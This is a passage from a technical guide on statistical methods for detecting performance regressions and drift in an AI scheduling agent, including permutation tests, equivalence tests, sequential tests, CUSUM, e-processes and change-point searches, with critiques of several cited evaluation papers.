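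This comparison does not account for both sides running the same tasks. A *paired* comparison computes the change on each task first, so differences in difficulty cancel. The standard error of the average change is then s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the changes and N is the number of tasks. Here the standard error is 5.3 points, and the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.01.

That p-value is too low. The run-to-run variance within these tasks implies a standard error of about 7.5 points, and real differences in how much the tasks changed could only increase it. The ten changes were probably more alike than usual by chance. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against applying formulas that assume normally distributed averages to fewer than a few hundred data points.

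A *permutation test* avoids that assumption. For each task, a program pools the eight results, randomly assigns four to "before" and four to "after", and recomputes the overall difference. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. For these ten tasks, it is 0.04. Tasks A, B, C and J don't affect the p-value, because each task's eight results are identical and shuffling them changes nothing.

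Another version swaps each task's four runs as a set. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, does this for 200 pairs of tasks with three runs per condition. In the clinic's data, six tasks got worse and none got better. Of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to swap those six, only two give a difference as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.03.

*McNemar's test* uses even less of the data. It reduces each task to a yes or no, such as "solved in all four runs", and counts only the tasks that switched. Six tasks met that standard before the change. Three of them no longer met it afterward, and no task switched the other way. If each switch was equally likely to go either way, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. The test ignores the declines in G, H and I, and it treats F, which lost two successes, the same as D, which lost one.

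The loss is not always this large. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), an agent attempted 43 tasks three times in each of two conditions, and a task passed if at least two runs succeeded. Six tasks switched, all in the same direction, which gave a p-value of 0.031. A permutation test that shuffled individual runs within each task gave 0.034. The two approaches can also disagree, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found when they clarified instructions for desktop agents. The within-task permutation test better suits an operator whose main measure is pass@1.

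### One run per task

When each task is run once before and once after the change, McNemar's test discards no information. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use an exact one-sided version to check whether compressing a language model has made it less accurate. Let b be the number of questions that only the original model answers correctly, and c the number that only the compressed model does. If accuracy hasn't changed, b should be distributed like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

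The test used benchmarks with 25,282 questions. Rerunning the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the score on 1.3% of questions, and switching hardware or software in ways that should theoretically be harmless changed it on up to 2.8%. None of these produced a significant decline in accuracy. One form of compression changed 8.7% of the scores with no loss of accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002). The two forms changed nearly the same number of scores, so only the direction of the changes showed which was worse.

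An agent's results change far more often. With the clinic's run variance of 0.10, two single runs of the same task disagree 20% of the time, because the probability of disagreement, 2p(1 − p), is twice the variance. If the operator runs 50 tasks once before the update and once after it, about ten will switch even if nothing has changed. With ten switches, a two-sided test detects a fall only if at least nine are in that direction, a net fall of 16 points. Detecting a smaller fall takes repeated runs or many more tasks.

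Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose scores rarely change. They removed 5,604 of one benchmark's 12,032 questions because the model got the same score on them in all ten trial runs. The remaining questions captured 86% to 89% of the changes that compressing the model later caused. For an API update, this method has the same drawback as Ndzomga's filter, because it removes tasks that the agent completes reliably and the update may break.

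### Tasks, families and days as the unit

Suppose the operator runs ten tasks 20 times each before the update and 20 times each after it. Nine tasks succeed every time, both before and after, and the tenth goes from 20 successes to none. The overall success rate falls from 100% to 90%, and treating the 200 runs in each period as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14 percentage points for the fall. The tenth task clearly broke, but the evidence about patients' requests in general is one broken task out of ten. If the ten tasks are a random sample of those requests, the 95% interval for the share affected runs from 0.3% to 45%.

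The first interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if 20 runs of one task were 20 different tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* makes the same point about pooling repeated answers to one question. Shuffling runs within tasks tests only whether anything changed on these particular tasks. To draw a conclusion about other tasks, the operator has to average the runs of each task and count each average as one observation.

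Tasks can also be related to one another. If ten tasks all use the same rescheduling function, one fault can break all of them. A *clustered* standard error allows for this. If d_i is the change on task i, d̄ is the average change and n is the number of tasks, it is

(1/n) × √( Σ over clusters (Σ over tasks in the cluster (d_i − d̄))² )

The clustered standard error formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so the standard error grows when task scores in a cluster change in the same direction, while independent changes tend to cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage. That figure is for a single score. The increase for a before-and-after comparison depends on how strongly the score changes are correlated within each cluster.

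The permutation test can also treat related tasks as a group. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software deployments, groups its tasks into 14 families and swaps the two models' results for a whole family at once. That gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible patterns of swaps. In one comparison, 24 of them were at least as extreme as the real result, for a p-value of 0.0015. The clinic would need at least six families to get a two-sided p-value below 0.05, because with five the smallest possible value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

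Days need the same treatment, because a day effect shifts every task's score at once. In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026), one model attempted the same 200 cases three times, and its average score ranged from 0.245 to 0.636. If the cases varied independently, each average would have a standard error of at most 0.035, so something must have affected whole rounds. The paper therefore adds a second, more cautious test that uses only the three averages on each side of the comparison.

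The clinic's operator can shuffle whole days between "before" and "after". The number of days then limits how low the p-value can go, however many runs each day contains. With three days on each side, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so the p-value can't go below 0.10. With four it can reach 0.03, and with five 0.008. A long baseline also lowers the limit. After 14 baseline days, two days with the new API can give a p-value below 0.02 if both are worse than every baseline day.

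If the supplier keeps both API versions running for a while, the operator can alternate between them and compare results from the same day. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) similarly mixes runs of different coding-agent configurations in a single queue, so that they share the machine's load and the time of day. Most of the day effect then cancels out, as task difficulty does.

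A *mixed-effects model* can account for tasks and days together. It adds an effect of the update to the task, day and run effects already used to split the baseline's variance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that, for one kind of cluster, such a model gives the same correction as clustered standard errors if results are equally correlated in every cluster. With only a few days, the permutation test is safer because it assumes less.

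### "No significant change" and "shown to be unchanged"

A comparison with few runs will usually find no significant change, even if there was a real one. With 200 runs on one day before the change and 200 on one day after, the clinic's test would miss a real fall of 5 points 78% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* reports such results as "no difference was detected" because none of its experiments was large enough to show that two configurations were equal.

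To show that the agent is unchanged, the operator has to choose a *margin* below which a change would not matter. For the clinic, this might be 5 points. An *equivalence test* then checks whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of 5 points or more. It consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and both must succeed. The operator gets the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the stricter 95% interval. If only a fall matters, the operator can use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks only the lower limit.

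The operator has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because afterward it is always possible to find one that the interval fits inside. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margins its results would have satisfied, but presents them only as limits on how large an effect could be. One estimate was close to zero, at −0.08 standard deviations, but the data could only rule out effects of 0.43 or more, so the paper calls that result inconclusive.

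An equivalence test can fail even with a margin as wide as 10 points. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) compared two ways of organizing AI work on 40 tasks. One of its estimates was a fall of exactly 10 points, so the p-value for equivalence was 0.50. A narrow margin needs much more data. *CoVeR* (2026), which tests a way for search agents to check their evidence using fewer resources, fixed a margin of 2 points beforehand and met it. On one data set it could not establish a margin of 1 point, because the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size.

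### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A non-inferiority test and a test for a fall can be combined into one rule with three verdicts. With a margin of 5 points, the operator computes the 90% interval for the change and applies the following rule:

| 90% interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely above −5 | Pass |
| Entirely below 0, and reaching −5 or lower | Fail |
| Includes both 0 and −5 | Inconclusive |

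With 1,000 runs over five days on each side of the change, the clinic's standard error is 1.9 points, so the interval extends about 3.1 points either way. An observed fall of 1 point passes, because the interval runs from −4.1 to +2.1. A fall of 2.5 points is inconclusive, and a fall of 4.5 fails. If nothing has changed, the agent passes about 84% of the time. With only one day of 200 runs on each side, it would pass about a third of the time, and most of the other results would be inconclusive.

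An agent can pass even if it really got worse. With enough runs, the interval might go from −2.3 to −0.7, which shows that the agent declined by an amount the operator had agreed to tolerate. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar set of verdicts but calls a difference real only if it is both significant and larger than the margin.

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's framework for testing agents, also has three verdicts but assigns them by a different rule. An agent fails if the observed fall is significant and at least as large as the margin. It passes if the fall is not significant and the test had enough power, for example 90%, to detect a fall as large as the margin. Any other result is inconclusive.

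Both parts of this rule are weaker than they look. With a margin of 5 points and exactly 90% power, an observed fall of 2.7 points passes, although its 90% interval extends to a fall of 5.5. An agent that has really fallen by 5 points passes 10% of the time, compared with 5% under an equivalence or non-inferiority test. The same agent gets a "fail" only about half the time, because half of observed falls will be smaller than the true one. According to Bhardwaj's theorem, it should get a "fail" at least 90% of the time. In the proof, Bhardwaj acknowledges that the observed fall may reach the margin only half the time, but wrongly concludes that both conditions hold together at least 90% of the time.

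### Stopping early with a sequential test

AgentAssay can also check during testing whether more runs are needed. It uses Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses, such as a success rate of 90% and a success rate of 80%. After each run, the test divides the result's probability under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. In this example, a success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12, and a failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69.

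The test stops when the total crosses one of two boundaries. If α is the permitted probability of failing a healthy agent and β that of passing a degraded one, the boundaries are ln(β/(1 − α)) and ln((1 − β)/α). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, they are −2.25 and +2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass the agent, and five failures in a row to fail it.

By Wald's formulas, this test needs about 54 runs on average, whether the true success rate is 90% or 80%. (Bhardwaj gives 34 runs for the degraded agent, but the formula in the paper yields 54.) A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 100. The sequential test's average rises when the true rate is between 80% and 90%. It is around 80 runs at a rate of about 85%, and a single test can take much longer.

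The SPRT treats the 90% as known. If that figure comes from a baseline, the error rates don't account for the baseline's uncertainty. The test also assumes independent runs, and if it stops after 20 successes in one afternoon, the operator has no information about other days. The clinic could require the test to run for a minimum number of days.

### Testing many measures

Testing 10 independent measures at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. With 20 measures, the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 measures would then need a p-value below 0.0025.

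*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni's but misses fewer real changes. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the p-values before that one are significant. Suppose five measures have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only the first is significant. Holm's first three thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the first two are significant.

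The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more permissive. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results below 5%, and here it would count the first four as significant. This method suits a search for clues about what an update affected, but Holm's is safer if each alarm leads to an expensive repair. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every comparison, so users can't correct only for the ones they consider worth reporting.

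Testing each task separately requires more runs. With 50 tasks, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.001. With four runs on each side of the change, even a task that goes from four successes to none has a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. A task needs at least seven runs on each side to reach the threshold, and with exactly seven it must go from always succeeding to always failing.

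Testing groups of tasks is more practical. The operator might sort the test set into booking, rescheduling and cancelling, and look for the group with the largest decline. Kübler and colleagues do this by measuring each group's decline in standard errors, taking the largest, and simulating how large it would be if nothing had changed, which accounts for having picked the worst group. In their experiments on artificial data, this worked best when only one group had declined, while pooling all the questions worked best when all the groups had. Running both tests and raising an alarm if either is significant can double the false-alarm rate, unless the operator halves the significance level for each.

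Requiring every group to pass causes the opposite problem. An unchanged agent with a 90% chance of passing in each of 20 independent groups will pass in all of them only 12% of the time. AgentAssay passes a set of test scenarios only if every scenario passes, so a large set needs many more runs per scenario to avoid constant inconclusive verdicts.

### One test for the whole trajectory

AgentAssay also offers a way to test many measures at once. It turns each trajectory into a vector of 14 numbers, including the share of calls to each tool, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and recoveries, and cost. It then compares the average vectors before and after the change with *Hotelling's T²*:

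T² = (n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) × (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the average vectors, and S is the table of variances and covariances within each side. With a single measure, T² is the square of the t-statistic. With several measures, S⁻¹ scales each difference by its usual variation between runs and accounts for measures that tend to move together.

Hotelling's T² test compares several measures jointly, so it can reveal a change that no single measure shows. Suppose an agent's tool calls and token use have a correlation of 0.9. After an update, mean calls rise by 0.3 standard deviations and mean tokens fall by 0.3. With 20 runs on each side, each measure has a t-statistic of only 0.95 in absolute value, far from significant. But calls and tokens rarely move in opposite directions, so T² is 18, well above the 5% significance threshold of 6.7.

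The T² test needs many more runs than measures because it has to estimate every correlation. AgentAssay reduces the problem by keeping only the combinations of measures that together account for 95% of the variance. The standard threshold for T² also assumes independent runs and roughly normal data. An operator can avoid assuming normality by repeatedly shuffling the before and after labels within tasks, or by whole days if there are day effects, and comparing the original T² with the values recomputed after each shuffle.

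Bhardwaj compared these methods on four models and three simple scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 25 repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and scenario. The main results were as follows:

| Method | Average new runs | Cost reduction | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | none | 0% |
| SPRT on pass or fail | 22 | 78% | 0% |
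| SPRT with trajectory vectors | 20.3 | 79.5% | 86% |
| Full system with stored trajectories | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The comparison of 86% with 0% is unfair because every agent succeeded in every run, so the pass-or-fail tests had no decline to detect and correctly found none. Bhardwaj also describes no deliberate change to any of the agents in this experiment, so we can't tell whether the trajectory test detected real differences or raised false alarms. If the batches it compared came from unchanged agents, 86% would be its false-alarm rate. The paper also reports the same results as 79% and 98% in the text but 86% and 94% in the table.

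The 78% saving in runs is real but close to the best case. An SPRT reaches its lower boundary in the fewest possible runs when every run succeeds, which is why it stopped after 22 runs every time. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, it would save about half the runs. The trajectory vectors added less than 2 percentage points to the saving.

The 100% saving doesn't apply to an API update. The full system made no new runs because it analysed stored trajectories, and trajectories recorded with version 1 of an API contain no information about version 2. Bhardwaj acknowledges in the theorem on stored trajectories that testing a new version requires new runs. The operator can still reuse the stored baseline as the "before" data if nothing else has changed.

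A fair test would introduce known changes, such as a renamed parameter or a slower API, and give every method the same number of runs. It would also run each method on unchanged agents to measure false alarms. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation. Until there are results, an operator who wants to use trajectory vectors should first run an A/A test on the baseline to check that the alarm rate is close to 5%.

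## Detecting a change of unknown date in logs

Many changes to an agent's environment are unannounced. If the clinic's supplier alters the scheduling API without telling anyone, the operator has no date at which to split the results into before and after. The operator can instead use a *monitor*, a rule that raises an alarm when incoming results no longer resemble the baseline, or search a stored log for the *change point*, when the distribution of results changed. Both methods check many possible dates, so they need stricter thresholds than a test for a known date.

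### What to feed the monitor

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) suggests reducing each interaction to one score and monitoring the sequence of scores. For the clinic, the score could be 1 for a failed booking and 0 for a successful one. Scores can come from scheduled runs of the fixed test set or from the production log, which records real patients' requests.

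Scheduled runs are easier to interpret because the tasks never change and a program can check the calendar after each run. But they cost money, and they can't reveal faults in types of requests missing from the test set. The production log costs nothing extra and covers whatever patients ask for. But nobody knows the right result of most requests, so the operator must rely on substitutes such as corrections by staff, transfers to a receptionist or errors per API call.

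A changing mix of requests can also lower the success rate in a production log without any drift. If an agent succeeds on 90% of new bookings and 50% of rescheduling requests, its overall success rate falls from 80% to 70% when rescheduling grows from a quarter to half of all requests during school holidays.

*Reweighting* removes this effect. The operator calculates the success rate for each type of request, then averages the rates using the baseline shares. In the holiday week, that gives 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%, the same as before. The reweighted rate is noisier when a type becomes rare. With 100 requests of each type, its standard error is 2.6 points. With 190 new bookings and only ten rescheduling requests, it is 4.3 points, because those ten requests still carry a quarter of the weight.

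*Stratifying*, or running a separate monitor for each type of request, also reveals faults that an average would hide. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in the quality of a language model's answers on one of six topics. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the drop, even when an expensive judge checked 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic could detect it with the same number of checks.

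Neither method helps with differences that the operator hasn't recorded. If patients start asking to reschedule several appointments at once, and these requests are still logged as "rescheduling", the success rate for that label will fall without any drift. An alarm from the production log is therefore a reason to check the fixed test set.

The operator can also monitor the model separately from the tools. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that a model gives for its first output token at different times. This inexpensive check found dozens of unexplained shifts across hundreds of API endpoints. Because the check doesn't involve the booking tools, a shift would suggest a change in the model or its serving software. The paper recommends using the check to trigger closer investigation.

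### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An operator might compare each day's results with the baseline at the 5% significance level. If nothing changes and the daily tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days. Testing a rolling average after every run also makes a false alarm more likely over time, although the alarms tend to cluster because successive averages overlap.

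Li studied how to tell a changed judge from a changed system by comparing three detectors on scores from a model judge. Each detector received the same scores, about 240 per stream, and Li repeated every condition 60 times on each of two data sets. In one real change, Li replaced the judge with a newer model that scored answers at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, Li told the judge to score more strictly. Each cell gives one figure for each data set.

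| Detector | False alarms without drift | Detected the newer judge | Detected the stricter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test at 5% | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

After each new score, the rolling z-test compares the average of recent scores with the baseline. On the first data set, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change, although the test seems to detect changes quickly.

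The *Page–Hinkley* detector adds up each score's departure from the normal average, minus a small allowance called the *slack*. Li set its threshold using 60 drift-free streams, and it stayed within the permitted false-alarm rate of 10% but missed most of the subtle changes. The e-process, explained in the next few pages, stayed within the same limit without needing drift-free streams to set a threshold. These were scores of single answers, so the detection rates may not carry over to an agent's bookings, but the z-test's failure will, because it comes from repeating the test.

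Popular monitoring tools can do even worse with small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no drift. The population stability index, which compares two histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days with 200. The usual alarm threshold of 0.2 does not depend on sample size, but with ten histogram bars and 50 records, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18.

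Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms in three other detectors, but the paper's detailed results list identical counts with and without the correction.

### CUSUM, one run at a time

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a standard way to accumulate evidence of a change. Suppose the clinic's agent normally fails 10% of its runs and the operator wants to know if that rises to 20%. After each run, CUSUM adds the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at 20% than at 10%:

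- A failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.693.
- A success adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.118.
- If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero.

| Run | Result | Step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | −0.118 | 0 |
| 2 | Failure | +0.693 | 0.693 |
| 3 | Success | −0.118 | 0.575 |
| 4 | Success | −0.118 | 0.458 |
| 5 | Failure | +0.693 | 1.151 |
| 6 | Failure | +0.693 | 1.844 |
| 7 | Success | −0.118 | 1.726 |

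The sequential probability ratio test uses the same steps, but it stops and passes the agent when the total gets low enough. CUSUM instead resets any negative total to zero and continues, because the change may still be to come. Without this reset, a long healthy period would build up a large negative total, which a later change would have to cancel before the operator saw an alarm.

The operator sets a threshold for the total. The *average run length* is the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that a threshold of ln(A) guarantees an average run length of at least A. For an average run length of at least 1,000, the threshold is ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

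If the failure rate rises to 20%, the average step is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or 0.044, so the total takes about 6.9/0.044, or 155 runs, to reach the threshold. The floor at zero makes the true average slightly shorter. Raising the threshold adds relatively little delay. Guaranteeing an average of at least 36,500 runs before a false alarm, a year's worth at 100 a day, requires a threshold of 10.5, which takes about 237 runs to reach.

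The guarantee is conservative. If the runs are independent and the healthy failure rate is exactly 10%, a threshold of 6.9 gives an average run length of about 35,000. A threshold of 3.5 would give roughly 1,000 and cut the detection delay to about 65 runs. But Shin and colleagues explain that setting a lower threshold requires good knowledge of the healthy process, which the operator may not have.

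CUSUM works best for the size of change it was designed for. With these steps, the total tends to rise only when the failure rate is above 14.5%. If the rate goes from 10% to 13%, the total still tends to fall between failures, and an alarm may take a long time. At 40%, by contrast, the average delay is only about 33 runs. Page–Hinkley works in much the same way. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) writes the one-sided version as

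S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + Z_t − μ₀ − δ)

where Z_t is the new score, μ₀ the normal average and δ the slack. With failures scored as 1, a normal average of 0.10 and a slack of 0.045, this is the clinic's CUSUM on a different scale.

An operator who doesn't know the size of the change can run several CUSUMs designed for different sizes and average their statistics before taking logarithms. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that such a mixture keeps the guaranteed average run length. Stratified monitoring also needs higher thresholds, because six monitors produce more false alarms than one. Adding ln(6), or about 1.8, to each threshold keeps the original guarantee for the group but delays detection by about 40 runs of the affected type.

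### E-processes as bets against "no change"

The same calculation can be interpreted as betting. The operator starts with 1 unit of money and bets everything they have on every run. A failure multiplies the money by 2, and a success multiplies it by 0.889. If the failure rate is 10%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.889, or 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is 20%, the expected multiplier is 1.11 and the money tends to grow.

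After the seven runs in the table, which contain three failures and four successes, the operator has 2³ × 0.889⁴, or 5.0 units. This amount is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against "no change". *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to stop failing agents mid-run, and gives the rule for turning the amount into an alarm. If nothing has changed, the probability that the amount *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check.

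The rule holds because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets by choosing when to stop. It requires only that each run's failure probability, given everything that happened before it, be 10% or less, so the runs need not be identical. The operator can change the stakes between runs, provided they choose each stake before seeing the result. Li's e-process based its stakes on earlier scores, which probably helped it detect changes that the fixed Page–Hinkley rule missed.

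A single e-process is poor at detecting a late change, because its value falls while the agent is healthy. After 500 runs at a 10% failure rate, the logarithm of its value is typically about −18. If the failure rate then rises to 20%, the e-process needs about 480 more runs to reach a value of 20.

An *e-detector* avoids this by starting a new bet of 1 unit before every run. CUSUM uses the value of the most successful bet. In the table, the bet that started with run 2 is the most successful. It is worth 5.62 units, and ln(5.62) gives the final total of 1.726. The *Shiryaev–Roberts* method adds up the values of all the bets.

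The operator puts in 1 unit before each run and makes only fair bets, so the expected sum is never more than the number of runs so far. The average run length, meaning the average number of runs the sum takes to reach 1,000, is therefore at least 1,000. The sum is always at least as large as the best bet, so Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts over CUSUM when both use the same threshold.

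Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point margins from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement was −1 or worse. The detector was set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. An operator could use the same approach for a score such as partial credit, which has known limits but doesn't follow a standard distribution.

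### Any false alarm, or too many of them

A monitor with an average run length of 1,000 can still raise a false alarm within the first 1,000 runs. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that signals at random with probability 1/1,000 on each observation. Its average run length is 1,000, but it has a 63% chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 observations and is certain to raise one eventually.

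Song distinguishes three kinds of guarantees about false alarms. A monitor can limit how often false alarms happen on average, the probability of any false alarm within a fixed period, or the probability of any false alarm ever. The last is the strictest and implies versions of the other two.

The strictest promise makes late changes harder to detect, because the operator has to divide a single unit of money among all the bets that will ever start. For example, the bet that starts with run j could get 1/(j(j + 1)) of a unit, since these fractions add up to 1. The bet that starts with run 1,000 then gets only about a millionth of a unit, and needs about 380 runs at a 20% failure rate to reach 20 units. The bet that starts with run 10,000 needs about 480.

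For a monitor that will run for years, limiting how often false alarms occur is usually more practical than limiting the chance of ever having one. If each alarm leads to an hour of checking, the clinic can accept one false alarm a year. Limiting the chance of any false alarm makes more sense if an alarm would end a contract or shut down the service.

### Searching a stored log for the date

Suppose patients complain in June, and the operator has 60 days of scheduled results but no monitor. A *retrospective* method considers every possible date, compares the results before and after it, and picks the date with the largest difference. For a split after day t of n days, a common measure is

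√(t(n − t)/n) × |average before − average after| / standard deviation of daily rates

If the success rate in a 60-day log fell by 5 points after day 40, and daily rates normally have a standard deviation of 3 points, the drop divided by its standard error is about 6.1. A value above 2.0 would be significant at the 5% level if the operator had fixed the date in advance, but the threshold rises to nearly 3 when the operator searches most of the 60 days for the largest value.

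In Song's simulations without any change, five methods had false-alarm rates of 4% to 6% when they tested a date fixed in advance, but 30% to 51% when they searched all the candidate dates with the same thresholds. The remedy is to shuffle the days many times, repeat the *whole search* on each shuffled log, and count how often the largest difference is at least as big as the one in the original log.

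Shuffling single days is wrong if neighbouring days resemble each other. Song simulated series of 120 observations without a change, in which each observation had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. A test that shuffled individual observations found a change in 488 of 1,000 series. Shuffling blocks of consecutive observations reduced the error, but it also made real changes harder to find:

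| What the test shuffled | False alarms | Real changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Single observations | 49% | 95% |
| Blocks of 5 | 10% | 70% |
| Blocks of 10 | 7% | 56% |
| Blocks of 15 | 6% | 41% |
| Blocks of 20 | 5% | 22% |

For the clinic, blocks of whole weeks would preserve any weekly pattern, but 60 days contain only eight full weeks. A six-month log would be much more useful.

Detecting a change is easier than dating it. In another of Song's simulations, one method detected 499 of 500 changes but typically placed them at observation 34, although the real change came after observation 60. A different score calculated from the same data gave a median estimate of 61. A wrong date could lead the clinic's operator to check the wrong entry in the supplier's release notes.

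Reporting a range of dates is safer than reporting a single date. Song describes a method that tests whether the log is compatible with a change on each date, then keeps every date that passes. The width of the range is proportional to the inverse square of the change, so a fall of 2 points gives a range roughly six times as wide as a fall of 5 points.

A single split can also miss a fault that starts and ends within the log. Suppose the API worked badly from day 26 to day 35 of the 60. A split after day 30 puts five bad days on each side, so the averages are equal. *Segmentation* methods look for several change points. The simplest finds the best split, then searches each part again. Others search many shorter periods, some of which will contain only the start or the end of the fault.

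### Sudden and gradual change

An API update usually causes a sudden change. Changes can also be gradual, for example if a clinic's database fills up with duplicate patient records and the agent picks the wrong one more often. The choice of baseline is crucial when the change is gradual.

For systems with natural drift, *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) recommends an adaptive baseline, which always uses the most recent observations, rather than a fixed one taken from an initial period. This constant updating is a serious drawback for an operator who wants to detect drift. If the agent's failure rate rises by half a point a week from 10%, it reaches 20% after 20 weeks. With 700 runs a week, the week-to-week difference has a standard error of almost 2 points, so a comparison with the previous week would hardly ever reveal the rise. The CUSUM above, with its fixed baseline of 10%,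 would usually raise an alarm before the rate reached 15%.

An adaptive baseline can also miss a sudden change if the monitor doesn't react in time. Song points out that once the reference and current periods both fall after the change, comparing them no longer reveals it.

Retrospective methods that assume a single jump will still give a date for a gradual change, usually around the middle of the decline. The operator should plot the weekly rates before looking for an event on that date. If the rates fall steadily, the change may not have come from a single event.

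### How monitors go wrong

All the guarantees above depend on assumptions about the healthy agent that day effects easily break. Suppose the API is slow for one day and 25 of the clinic's 100 runs fail. On average, that day adds 8.5 to the CUSUM total, enough to take it from zero past the threshold of 6.9 and raise an alarm even though there has been no drift.

The operator can instead treat each day as one observation. If daily success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, a CUSUM for a 5-point fall adds (5/9) × (d − 2.5) each day, where d is the number of points by which that day's rate is below the baseline. A normal day subtracts about 1.4, and a day 5 points below the baseline adds the same amount. A single day 15 points below would add 6.9. Capping the daily step at 2.5 ensures that an alarm needs at least three bad days. The cap can't increase false alarms, because it can only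 lower the running total, but it delays the detection of a real 5-point fall from about five days to six. A fault that lasts several days could still set off the monitor.

A baseline with too few runs can also make false alarms much more frequent. If 20 of 200 baseline runs fail, the estimated failure rate is 10%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The true rate could easily be 12%, and then the average run length at a threshold of 6.9 would be below 4,000 instead of 35,000. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) that a model learned from limited data is almost certain to be slightly wrong, so with enough observations a monitor can be expected to reject it even if nothing has changed.

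They solve this by using a range of plausible baselines and making only bets that are fair for every value in it. In their example, an agent's move should succeed between 65% and 85% of the time. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure has an expected multiplier of at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.995, so the bet is allowed. If a change raises the success rate to 95%, the expected multiplier becomes 1.065.

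The clinic could assume that the healthy failure rate is anywhere up to 12%. Each failure would then add ln(0.20/0.12), or 0.511, and each success would subtract 0.095. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 270 runs instead of 155. A larger baseline sample would narrow the range of plausible healthy rates and remove some of the added delay.

Setting thresholds from past data also takes more healthy data than operators may expect. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) ran ten CUSUMs, one in each direction for each of five measures, and stopped at the first alarm. This produces more false alarms than running any one of them alone, so each was meant to have a false-alarm probability of at most 0.5%. But the experiment had only two healthy series for setting the thresholds, and a false-alarm rate measured on two series can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The paper acknowledges that it did not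 confirm its intended guarantee.

Sadhuka and colleagues say that an operator using their method of setting thresholds needs at least 59 healthy examples to be 95% confident of keeping the false-alarm probability below 5%. Their formula gives about 600 for a limit of 0.5%. If each example is a month of monitoring, nobody will have that many, so the operator will have to set the threshold mathematically or from simulated months with realistic day effects.

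### Monitors that kept firing

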